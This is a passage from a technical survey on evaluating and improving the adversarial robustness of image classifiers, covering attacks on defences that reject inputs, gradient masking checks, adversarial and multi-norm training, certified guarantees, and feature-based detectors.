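
The plain attack found an error of 2.6% on the confidence-calibrated network, barely above its clean error of 2.1%. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the network was almost immune. On the ordinary adversarially trained network, the same attack found more than half of the errors that all the attacks together later found. A weak attack therefore underestimates error more on the network that is harder to search.

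Starting the attack from a random point worked slightly better than starting from the clean input against ordinary adversarial training, but much worse against the confidence-calibrated network. This is probably because the calibrated network's probabilities barely change near the edge of the perturbation budget, so the search has almost no gradient to follow there.

### Many attempts and the worst result for each picture

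An attacker needs only one success per picture and can try as often as time allows. Stutz and colleagues therefore run seven attacks for L∞ changes. Two are versions of PGD. One uses the usual loss and 50 starts, and the other uses their confidence objective and 11 starts.

The other five attacks need only the network's outputs and try to raise its confidence in a wrong label. One estimates the gradient from the network's responses to 50 random variations of the picture, again from 11 starts. Another changes single pixels by the full budget, from ten starts. The Square attack makes random changes to square regions and keeps those that help. Square and another attack, Geometry, run once each. The first six attacks add up to 84 runs, and the seventh tries 5,000 random changes.

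Stutz and colleagues found that the step size was much harder to tune for L1 and L0, and that PGD easily got stuck under L0. They therefore added another gradient-free attack, Corner Search, for L0.

For each picture, the evaluation keeps the most confident wrong answer from all the attack runs and counts an error if its confidence passes the threshold. This gives a much higher error than averaging over attacks. If five attacks each fool the network on a different 10% of the pictures, the average error is 10%, but an attacker who can use all five succeeds on 50%.

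The SVHN results show how much this can matter:

| Network | Best single run | Next four runs | All runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0%, 51.9%, 51.6%, 51.4% | 56.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 23.6% | 13.7%, 13.6%, 12.6%, 12.5% | 39.1% |

One good attack run found nearly all the errors in the network with ordinary adversarial training. Different runs fooled the confidence-calibrated network on different pictures, so even the best run missed about 150 of the 1,000 test pictures that could be attacked successfully by another run. The confidence-calibrated network leads by 28.5 percentage points if each network is judged by the best single run against it, and by 16.9 if the results of all runs are combined.

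Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack, which is true when the attacker has little time. But robust error depends on whether a harmful change exists, not on how long it takes to find. The 39.1% is therefore a lower bound, and a stronger attack by Chen and colleagues later found more errors in this type of network.

*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for attacks, calls this combination of attacks bundling and treats random restarts as one form of it. The note also explains how to divide limited computing time. An attacker who knows the threshold should stop working on pictures whose wrong answers already pass it and use the time on the others. But if the evaluator wants results for several thresholds, it makes sense to keep raising confidence after a success. The most confident wrong answer for a picture passes every threshold that a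 less confident one would, so one set of attacked pictures can be used for all the thresholds.

### Forcing a refusal or getting a wrong answer accepted

Measuring Chen and colleagues' robustness curve requires two attacks. The inner attack searches for a perturbation within the fraction α of the budget that makes the network refuse, and the outer attack searches for one within the full budget that makes the network accept a wrong answer.

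Against a confidence threshold, the outer attack targets each wrong label in turn, raises the logarithm of its probability, and keeps the best result. With ten classes, this takes nine searches instead of one, but the attack can't get stuck on a wrong label whose probability is the highest early on but then stops rising.

The inner attack has to lower the highest probability, whichever label it belongs to. The direction of that search can change abruptly when another label takes the lead, so Chen and colleagues replace the largest logit with a smooth approximation:

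$$\max_k z_k \approx \frac{1}{s}\log\sum_k e^{s z_k}$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the approximation of the largest logit is 2.41 with s = 1 and 2.00 with s = 100, the value they use.

They apply the same plan to defences that refuse in other ways:

| The network refuses if | To force a refusal | To get a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| its confidence is too low | lower the highest probability | raise a wrong label's probability |
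| an extra "refuse" label wins | raise that label's probability | raise a wrong label's probability |
| confidence times a learned second score is too low | lower both | raise the second score and a wrong label's probability |
| a short search nearby changes the label | get different labels before and after the search | get the same wrong label before and after |

The last rule is their own defence. The network runs a few steps of PGD from the input x, ends at a nearby point T(x), and refuses if the two have different labels. To get the wrong label j accepted, an attacker looks for a picture x′ that maximises

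$$\log f_j(x')+\log f_j(T(x'))$$

This sum is high only if label j is likely at both points. To force a refusal, the attacker can change the plus to a minus, so that label j is likely at x′ but unlikely at T(x′).

### When the refusal test has no usable gradient

PGD needs to know how the objective changes with the picture, but T(x) is the result of a search and has no simple formula or derivative. Chen and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attack computes T(x) exactly when it evaluates the objective. When it computes the gradient, it pretends that T(x) moves exactly as x does:

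$$\nabla_x\,\ell(T(x))\approx\nabla_u\,\ell(u)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

Here ℓ is the part of the objective that depends on T(x). The approximation is reasonable because the defence searches only a small area. On CIFAR-10, the search radius is 0.0055, compared with an attack budget of 0.031.

The attack takes a lot of computation because each of its steps repeats the defence's search. On CIFAR-10, the search has ten steps and the attack has 200. The attack is run for every combination of nine wrong labels, six starts and three step sizes, so attacking one picture takes over 300,000 search steps.

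Chen and colleagues compared this attack with two that ignore T(x). One raises the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, and the other is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including Square, that need no manual tuning. It is designed only to change the label, not to push a picture further once the label is wrong. The table shows the error with detection for networks that combine ordinary adversarial training with this defence.

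| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 2.4% | 35.8% | 39.3% |
| Raise confidence in a wrong label | 2.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Raise it at both x′ and T(x′) | 3.9% | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| All combined | 3.9% | 44.2% | 43.3% |

AutoAttack alone would have understated the error on SVHN by more than eight percentage points. An attack that simply aimed for high confidence found most of the errors AutoAttack missed, and including T(x) in the attack added little on the two colour datasets. On MNIST, though, the two attacks that ignore T(x) missed over a third of the errors.

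Results were less consistent for the attacks that force a refusal. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the simplest attack, which lowers the confidence at x′, was always the strongest. Perhaps its exact gradient helped more than the better-matched objectives of the other attacks, which rely on an approximate gradient. On MNIST, the best attack depended on how the network was trained. With ordinary adversarial training, lowering the confidence at both points produced an error of 87.7% (counting refusals as errors), while seeking different labels at the two points produced only 34.2%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, seeking different labels was the best attack, producing an error of 99.6%. The refusal rule was the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not have picked the best attack from the rule alone.

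### Signs that an attack has failed

Gradient masking means that harmful changes to a picture exist but the gradient does not lead to them. The network's output may be almost flat around the picture, or it may change in jumps. Gradient attacks then fail and the measured error is low, although an attacker who searches differently can still succeed. Several checks can reveal gradient masking.

Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks. The gradient gives an attacker more information than the outputs alone, so if an attack without it finds more errors, the gradient is probably misleading.

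Restarting an attack from different points can matter more when the network may refuse. For networks that must answer, Mądry and colleagues found that 100,000 starts led to nearly the same loss, so restarts should add little. But when Stutz and colleagues attacked a network that may refuse, more restarts raised the error from 23.6% to 39.1%, and further runs might raise it again. A longer search does not replace restarts. When they doubled the steps from 1,000 to 2,000, the error rose by only half a point, which could easily be mistaken for convergence.

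Error should also rise to nearly 100% when attackers have no limit on how much they can change the image. They could replace it with a clean image from another class, which the network would usually accept. If the measured error stays low even then, the attack has failed.

For the same reason, error should never fall when the attacker gains more options. The results of Stutz and colleagues fail this check. Their L2 budget of 2 allows every change that their L∞ budget of 0.03 does, yet their confidence-calibrated network had a lower error under L2 attacks, at 29.0% versus 39.1% on SVHN and 52.2% versus 68.4% on CIFAR-10. The thresholded error divides by the number of accepted pictures, which may also grow, but this could explain a few points at most. The L2 attacks must have failed on many pictures where the L∞ attacks succeeded. Adding the L∞ results to the L2 test would have raised both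 L2 figures.

### What recent papers test

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017, by breaking ten detectors, that testing a detector requires attacks that target the detector itself. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, still list this as a requirement for a credible evaluation. They also ask evaluators to include attacks the defence was not trained on, to check that every altered image stays within the budget, and to report how often the attack fools the classifier. Without that success rate, a detector may be credited with stopping attacks that would not have fooled the classifier anyway.

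Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, show how much the first requirement matters. Their detector looks for unusual jumps between a network's layers. On CIFAR-10, it separated clean images from AutoAttack images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999, when the attack took no account of the detector. They then ran PGD on both goals at once, minimising

$$-L(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

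where L is the classifier's loss, D is the detector's score, which is high for suspicious inputs, and λ sets the balance between them. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 5% of clean images refused, this attack succeeded on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, depending on λ.

Fooling the classifier and evading the detector often conflict. On 99.8% of the images examined, the direction that best fooled the classifier pointed partly against the one that lowered a main component of the detector's score. Orthogonal-PGD, a 2021 attack, handles this by working toward one goal in directions that barely affect the other. It succeeded on only 66% of the images here, so testing with it alone would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

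To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, a gradient-free attack, with 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 2.4% of images. This is weak evidence against gradient masking, because SimBA received only the classifier's outputs and did not try to lower the detector's score. A proper check would have let it query both the classifier and the detector. Yun and colleagues leave restarts, stronger attacks on the detector and query attacks to future work. With λ = 1, the share of images that survived the attack had a standard deviation of eight percentage points over five runs, so keeping the worst result per image across runs might well raise the attacker's success rate.

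Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network to check the classifier's answers and test the pair against three L∞ attacks: PGD, PGD with an adaptive step size, and an attack that starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them with PGD against the checking network. On CIFAR-10, 57.1% to 57.5% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the check. Every retained image stayed within the perturbation budget. Across all their tests, the attacks fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time.

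The close agreement between the three attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because all three finish with a gradient search against the same target and could fail together if the gradient were misleading. The paper mentions no restarts. It also reports each attack separately, so it does not show how many images at least one attack could get past the network. Each attack also had to reach a wrong label chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker could aim for whichever wrong label was easiest to reach.

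## How far adversarially trained CNNs resist attacks they were not trained on

Adversarially trained networks now resist the attack used in training far better than they did in 2017, but much less of that protection extends to other attacks. A reject option might provide the missing protection.

### Robust accuracy on the training attack

Standard adversarial training has to produce both accuracy and stability from a single loss. TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates the two. One term penalises mistakes on clean pictures, and the other penalises changes in the network's output within the budget:

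$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list is from another. If a network assigns a clean picture 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", an attack that shifts this to 60% and 40% has a KL of 0.23, and one that reverses the two has a KL of 1.76. The KL term does not use the correct label, so it is small whenever attacks within the budget barely change the probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong. A larger β usually gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.

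RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy (one minus robust error) with AutoAttack. It lowers a network's figure when someone finds a stronger attack. Its main CIFAR-10 test uses an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, the numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.8% | 0.0% |
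| Mądry and colleagues (2017), WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019), WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network as the record holder, but an attacker can change the network's label for about a fifth of the clean pictures it labels correctly.

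Much of the progress since TRADES comes from additional training data. Without the extra photographs, the 2020 network had a robust accuracy of only 57.1% and a clean accuracy of 85.3%. Larger networks are also more robust. With the same 100 million synthetic images, an 18-layer network reached a robust accuracy of 58.5%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4%, and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different CIFAR-10 network as the most robust, with 75.3% accuracy against AutoAttack alone. This is the 2024 network with MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in internal features, added after training. RobustBench ranks it second because an adaptive attack using BPDA, the gradient approximation described earlier, cut its accuracy to 73.1%.

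This also casts some doubt on the ImageNet record. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey also uses MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 78.8%, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 is 62.1%, again measured only with AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack lowered a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3% on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

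*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a larger advance on ImageNet, where training on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion images, raised the record accuracy under L∞ attacks by 11.4 percentage points. The previous leaderboard record was 59.6%, so the new one is probably about 71%. Both of these ImageNet networks are vision transformers rather than CNNs, meaning they relate patches across the whole picture.

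Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared networks of the same architecture and found that the adversarially trained ones averaged 7.9 points lower than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training also takes much longer, because an update with ten PGD steps needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

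### What happens outside the training attack

Adversarially trained networks can lose their protection when attacks in the same norm are somewhat larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just above that limit. The network's first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels. Because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, thresholds can erase changes of up to 0.3, but not much larger ones.

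Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of attack in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on L2 changes of up to 0.5 and another on L∞ changes of up to 8/255, then ran twelve attacks on both. StAdv warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts the colours of the whole picture. The last eight attacks in the table come from a benchmark described below.

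| Attack | L2-trained | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| L2, 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Gabor | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Pixel | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| JPEG | 64.2% | 54.0% |
| Elastic | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Wood | 70.9% | 64.2% |
| Glitch | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1% | 39.4% |
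| Average of twelve | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Worst attack for each picture | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks also protects against some unrelated attacks. For example, the L2-trained network kept 80% accuracy under the Glitch attack. But the protection is uneven, and an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks succeeds on nearly every image.

The results are uneven partly because some attacks are stronger than others. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74, more than three times the budget used to train the L2 network. This may explain much of that network's drop to 29.4%, but it does not explain the failures under StAdv, which warps images, because neither the L2 nor the L∞ norm measures warping well.

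### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues have expanded their benchmark of unforeseen attacks since 2019. The latest version, ImageNet-UA, has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a differentiable function A that turns an image x and hidden variables δ into an altered image A(x, δ). PGD searches over values of δ with norm at most ε. In the Wood attack, δ controls a wood-grain pattern of concentric rings laid over the image.

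Eight of the attacks count towards the main score. They include Wood and four kinds described earlier: Elastic (warping), JPEG, Snow and Gabor (striped noise). Of the other three, Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels in each bar. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel averages the colour within blocks.

The score, UA2, is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength. Attackers have full access to the network. Defenders may not train on any of the eight attacks, but they may use the other eleven to tune their defences.

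The table compares adversarially trained CNNs with ordinary ones. ResNet-50 is a widely used older design, and ConvNeXt is a newer one. The budgets are the ones used in training, and the L∞ row shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 5 | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
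| None (clean) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.1 | 87.3 |
| L∞ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
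| UA2 (average of the last eight) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 22.3 | 19.2 |

L∞ training raised the ResNet-50's average over the eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0% but lowered its clean accuracy by over 21 points. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it reached 13.9%. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack; on the other seven, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%. In the CIFAR-10 results above, L∞ training has the higher average over the same eight attacks, at 51.4% compared with 49.6% for L2 training. The evidence that either norm transfers better is therefore weak.

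A network can also score well without adversarial training. The large ConvNeXt-V2 was not adversarially trained and has no resistance to L∞ attacks, yet its UA2 score is close to that of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt. It had more weights and more training images, so this is not a fair test of adversarial training. An ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size as the adversarially trained one scored only 9.7%, with 83.8% clean accuracy. At equal size, adversarial training more than doubled the score but lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight points.

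UA2 averages accuracy over attacks, so it overstates how safe a network is from an attacker who can choose the attack. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt has 2.5% accuracy against Kaleidoscope, so it can have at most 2.5% accuracy against an attacker who uses the best attack for each picture.

Two changes improve transfer without adding more attacks to training. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues combined L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. This raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that first cuts an image into patches. This improved robustness to L∞ attacks and, even more, to L1 and L2 attacks not used in training.

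### Training on several attacks at once

If the defender knows which attacks to expect, the obvious remedy is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for this in 2019. For K attacks with sets of allowed changes $S_1,\dots,S_K$, they are

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\delta\in S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\qquad\qquad\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

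The average objective trains on every attacked version of a picture, while the maximum objective trains only on the most damaging one, which matches an attacker who can choose the attack. Both require running all K attacks on each picture. Picking one attack at random for each batch takes less computation.

Multi-steepest descent, which Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced in 2020, combines the searches for damaging changes under different norms into one. At each step, it computes the best move under L∞, L2 and L1, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and continues from the result with the highest loss. Because it can switch norms between steps, it can find changes that separate searches miss.

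Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared some of these methods on CIFAR-10, using L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColor attacks. The table also includes a network trained only on L2 attacks.

| Training | Clean | Average of four attacks | Worst attack for each picture | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.2% | 36.3% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Average objective | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
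| Maximum objective | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Training on all four attacks greatly improves robustness against an attacker who can choose among them. The maximum objective did best, but it took seven times as long as training on L2 alone and lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Choosing an attack at random did as well as the average objective in a quarter of the time. All of these methods need access to the attacks during training, so their results on these four don't measure resistance to a fifth.

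### Why robustness to different norms can conflict

Training on more attacks can also lower robustness to each one. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

Suppose that every picture has the label +1 or −1. One bright pixel equals the label. Each of 10,000 faint pixels equals 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single faint pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

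An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every faint number until the averages match the wrong label but can barely change the bright pixel, so a network that resists this attacker must rely on the bright pixel. A network that resists an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 must instead rely on the faint numbers, because that attacker can flip the bright pixel but can change the sum of the faint numbers by at most 2.

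A network that must label every picture cannot resist both attacks. The L∞ attack leaves a "+1" picture with a bright pixel of +1 and faint numbers that average −0.03, and the L1 attack leaves a "−1" picture with exactly the same pattern. Any label the network gives this pattern is wrong for one of the two pictures, so if both labels are equally common, accuracy against an attacker who can choose either attack is at most 50%.

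In this example, a network could resolve the conflict by refusing to answer unless the bright pixel and the sum agree. Neither attacker can change both, so the network would refuse or correctly classify nearly every attacked picture. It would refuse only about 0.1% of clean pictures. The rule would fail against an attacker who could use both budgets at once.

Real images need not behave like this, and the experimental evidence for a conflict is mixed. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, robust accuracy reached only 50%, but they attribute part of this to gradient masking during training. OpenAI found that hardening a network against L∞ attacks at first also improved its accuracy under L1 attacks, but further hardening reduced its L1 accuracy and left its L∞ accuracy about the same.

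### Training on one broad attack

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the list of attacks with a single broad one. It limits how different two pictures look, using an estimate based on the hidden layers of an image classifier:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Here φ(x) is the vector of scaled activations in those layers. During training, the attacker may make any change that keeps d below a limit, including warping the image, recolouring it or adding noise.

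Training may cover most of a test attack even when the defender did not know that attack in advance. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual attack was the strongest that Laidlaw and colleagues tested and included a large portion of the others. Good results on those other attacks therefore show the benefit of training against a broad attack more than an ability to generalise beyond it.

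Perceptual training gives a modest gain on ImageNet-UA, a harder test. On a 100-class version, Kang and colleagues found that it raised the UA2 score to 26.2%, from 22.6% for the best norm-based training. They used the smaller version to save computation, because the perceptual attack has to run the image through the hidden layers at every step to check the distance.

### Making the network less sensitive

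Another approach keeps a single training attack but penalises the network for reacting strongly to it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal split a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. They define the variation of h over a set of allowed changes N as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures. Let S be the training attack and T a stronger test attack that includes every change in S. The expected losses under the two attacks then satisfy

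$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output of g. The argument is short. For any picture, the worst version under S and the worst version under T both belong to T. The distance between their features is therefore at most the maximum in V(h, T), and the loss can grow by at most ρσ times that distance.

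The defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore add the variation over S to the training loss and assume that a small variation over S implies a small one over T. The guarantee can fail if this assumption is wrong. For example, a network might be unaffected by small L∞ changes but strongly affected by a warp.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later proved a similar bound that does not require T to include S. Their bound uses the distance between the logits of the clean picture and those of its attacked versions, which suggests penalising that distance directly. They tested both penalties, along with a simpler one that uses random noise instead of an attack. The table shows the effect on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network under the twelve attacks listed earlier.

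| Penalty | Clean | L∞ | StAdv | ReColor | Average of twelve | Worst of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| Variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 62.1% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| Distance from clean logits | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Distance under random noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

The penalties can be applied without knowing the new attack, and the first two lower clean accuracy by only two or three points. But the gains are mainly against StAdv and ReColor, and an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks still succeeds on over 90% of pictures. Random noise gave the most protection against StAdv but reduced accuracy against the attack used in training by ten points.

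The variation penalty also improves perceptual training. Kang and colleagues added it and raised the UA2 score on the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA from 26.2% to 29.5%.

### Adding attacks as they appear

Continual robust training is meant for defenders who cannot anticipate every attack at first. The defender trains the network on the known attacks, deploys it, and briefly trains it further whenever a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues start with L2 attacks and then add StAdv, L∞ and ReColor in turn. The initial training takes 100 passes through the data, and each addition takes ten.

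Training only on the newest attack reduces the network's robustness to earlier ones. After further training on StAdv alone, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When training then moved to L∞ attacks, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. The defender therefore has to keep training on the old attacks. One way is to use the maximum objective. Another, which takes less compute, is to draw one attack per batch, choosing more often the attacks on which the network currently performs poorly.

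The next table compares the maximum objective with this lower-compute method plus the penalty on logit distance. It shows accuracy against the worst of all four attacks, including those the defender has not yet seen.

| Attacks seen so far | Maximum objective | Weighted choice with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.2% | 31.3% |
| L2, StAdv | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| L2, StAdv, L∞ | 34.8% | 35.5% |
| All four | 36.0% | 34.9% |
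| Total hours | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Final clean accuracy | 83.6% | 87.6% |

The penalty helps most before the new attacks are added to training. When trained only on L2 attacks, the penalised network was already about as robust to the four attacks as networks trained on all of them with the average objective. However, the StAdv and ReColor attacks in this test took only 20 steps. Longer attacks with restarts might lower these figures, especially if the penalty flattens the gradients that the attacks follow.

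Adding StAdv to training then halved the penalised network's accuracy against the worst attack, from 31.3% to 15.3%. The drop came from L∞ attacks, which the defender had not yet seen and against which accuracy fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. Training on a new attack can thus remove accidental protection against other attacks, and a defender who tests only known attacks would not notice.

By the end, both versions had nearly matched the 37.4% reached by training on all four attacks from the start with the maximum objective, in less than half the time. This may not carry over to other data, since training on all the attacks from the start did better on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Continual training also requires access to the new attack. Until someone notices the attack and updates the network, its only protection is whatever robustness transfers from earlier training.

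### Guarantees for several norms

All the figures so far depend on how strong the test attacks were. Certified training instead aims to produce a network for which it can be proved that no allowed change to an input alters the predicted label. Croce and Hein showed in 2020 that guarantees for L1 and L∞ together can also cover the norms in between, including L2, without training on those norms.

Their argument uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. If a linear classifier gives the correct label for every change within an L1 budget and every change within an L∞ budget, it also gives the correct label for every weighted average of such changes. When the L1 budget is a whole multiple of the L∞ budget and the picture has enough numbers, these averages include every change with an L2 size of up to

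$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}$$

With the CIFAR-10 budgets of Stutz and colleagues (24 in L1 and 0.03 in L∞), this gives an L2 guarantee of 0.85, compared with 0.43 from the L1 guarantee alone and 0.03 from the L∞ guarantee alone. The result holds only while the changes stay within one linear region, so training must also push the region's boundaries away from the training images.

The defender needs two related attack families but not the L2 attack. The guarantee does not cover warps, snow or other changes that exceed the norm budgets. Provably robust networks also tend to have much lower clean accuracy. One on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard, certified only for L∞ changes of 8/255, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% and a clean accuracy of 44.7%, about half the record holder's.

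## Detectors added to an ordinarily trained network

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and gives uneven protection against attacks not used in training. A detector might avoid both problems. The defender keeps an ordinarily trained classifier and adds a test to reject inputs that look abnormal. If the test detects attacks in general, it should also catch attacks that nobody foresaw.

### What the detectors measure

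The simplest detector is a confidence threshold, which needs no added components but gives an ordinarily trained network almost no protection. At the usual 1% clean rejection rate, Stutz and colleagues measured a thresholded error of 100% on CIFAR-10 under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and 84.7% under L0 attacks.

Most other detectors use the network's features, the lists of numbers that its hidden layers compute from a picture. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, stores the average features μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features of clean images vary around those averages. Its score is the distance to the nearest class average:

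$$M(x)=\min_k\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little across clean images. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed as a detection score the same year, measures how quickly an input gains neighbours as the radius around it grows. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours. In a five-dimensional region it gives 32 times as many. If $r_i$ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k clean images, the estimate is

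$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

Attacks are thought to move images into regions that extend in many directions, which would give those images higher values. Both detectors usually compute a score at several layers and combine the scores with a small classifier, which the defender trains on clean and attacked images.

Deep neural rejection can be trained without attacked images. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) fit a support vector machine to the features from each of three network layers. This type of classifier compares an input with stored training examples. The similarity between the input's features $z$ and a stored example $z_i$ is $e^{-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2}$, which is close to 1 when the two are near each other and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A fourth support vector machine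 combines the outputs of the first three, and the system refuses any input for which no class scores above a threshold.

Comparing each input with all the stored points takes time. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) fixes the number of stored points in advance and learns their positions and widths during training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of stored points in the three-layer detector from over 25,000 to about 1,000, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

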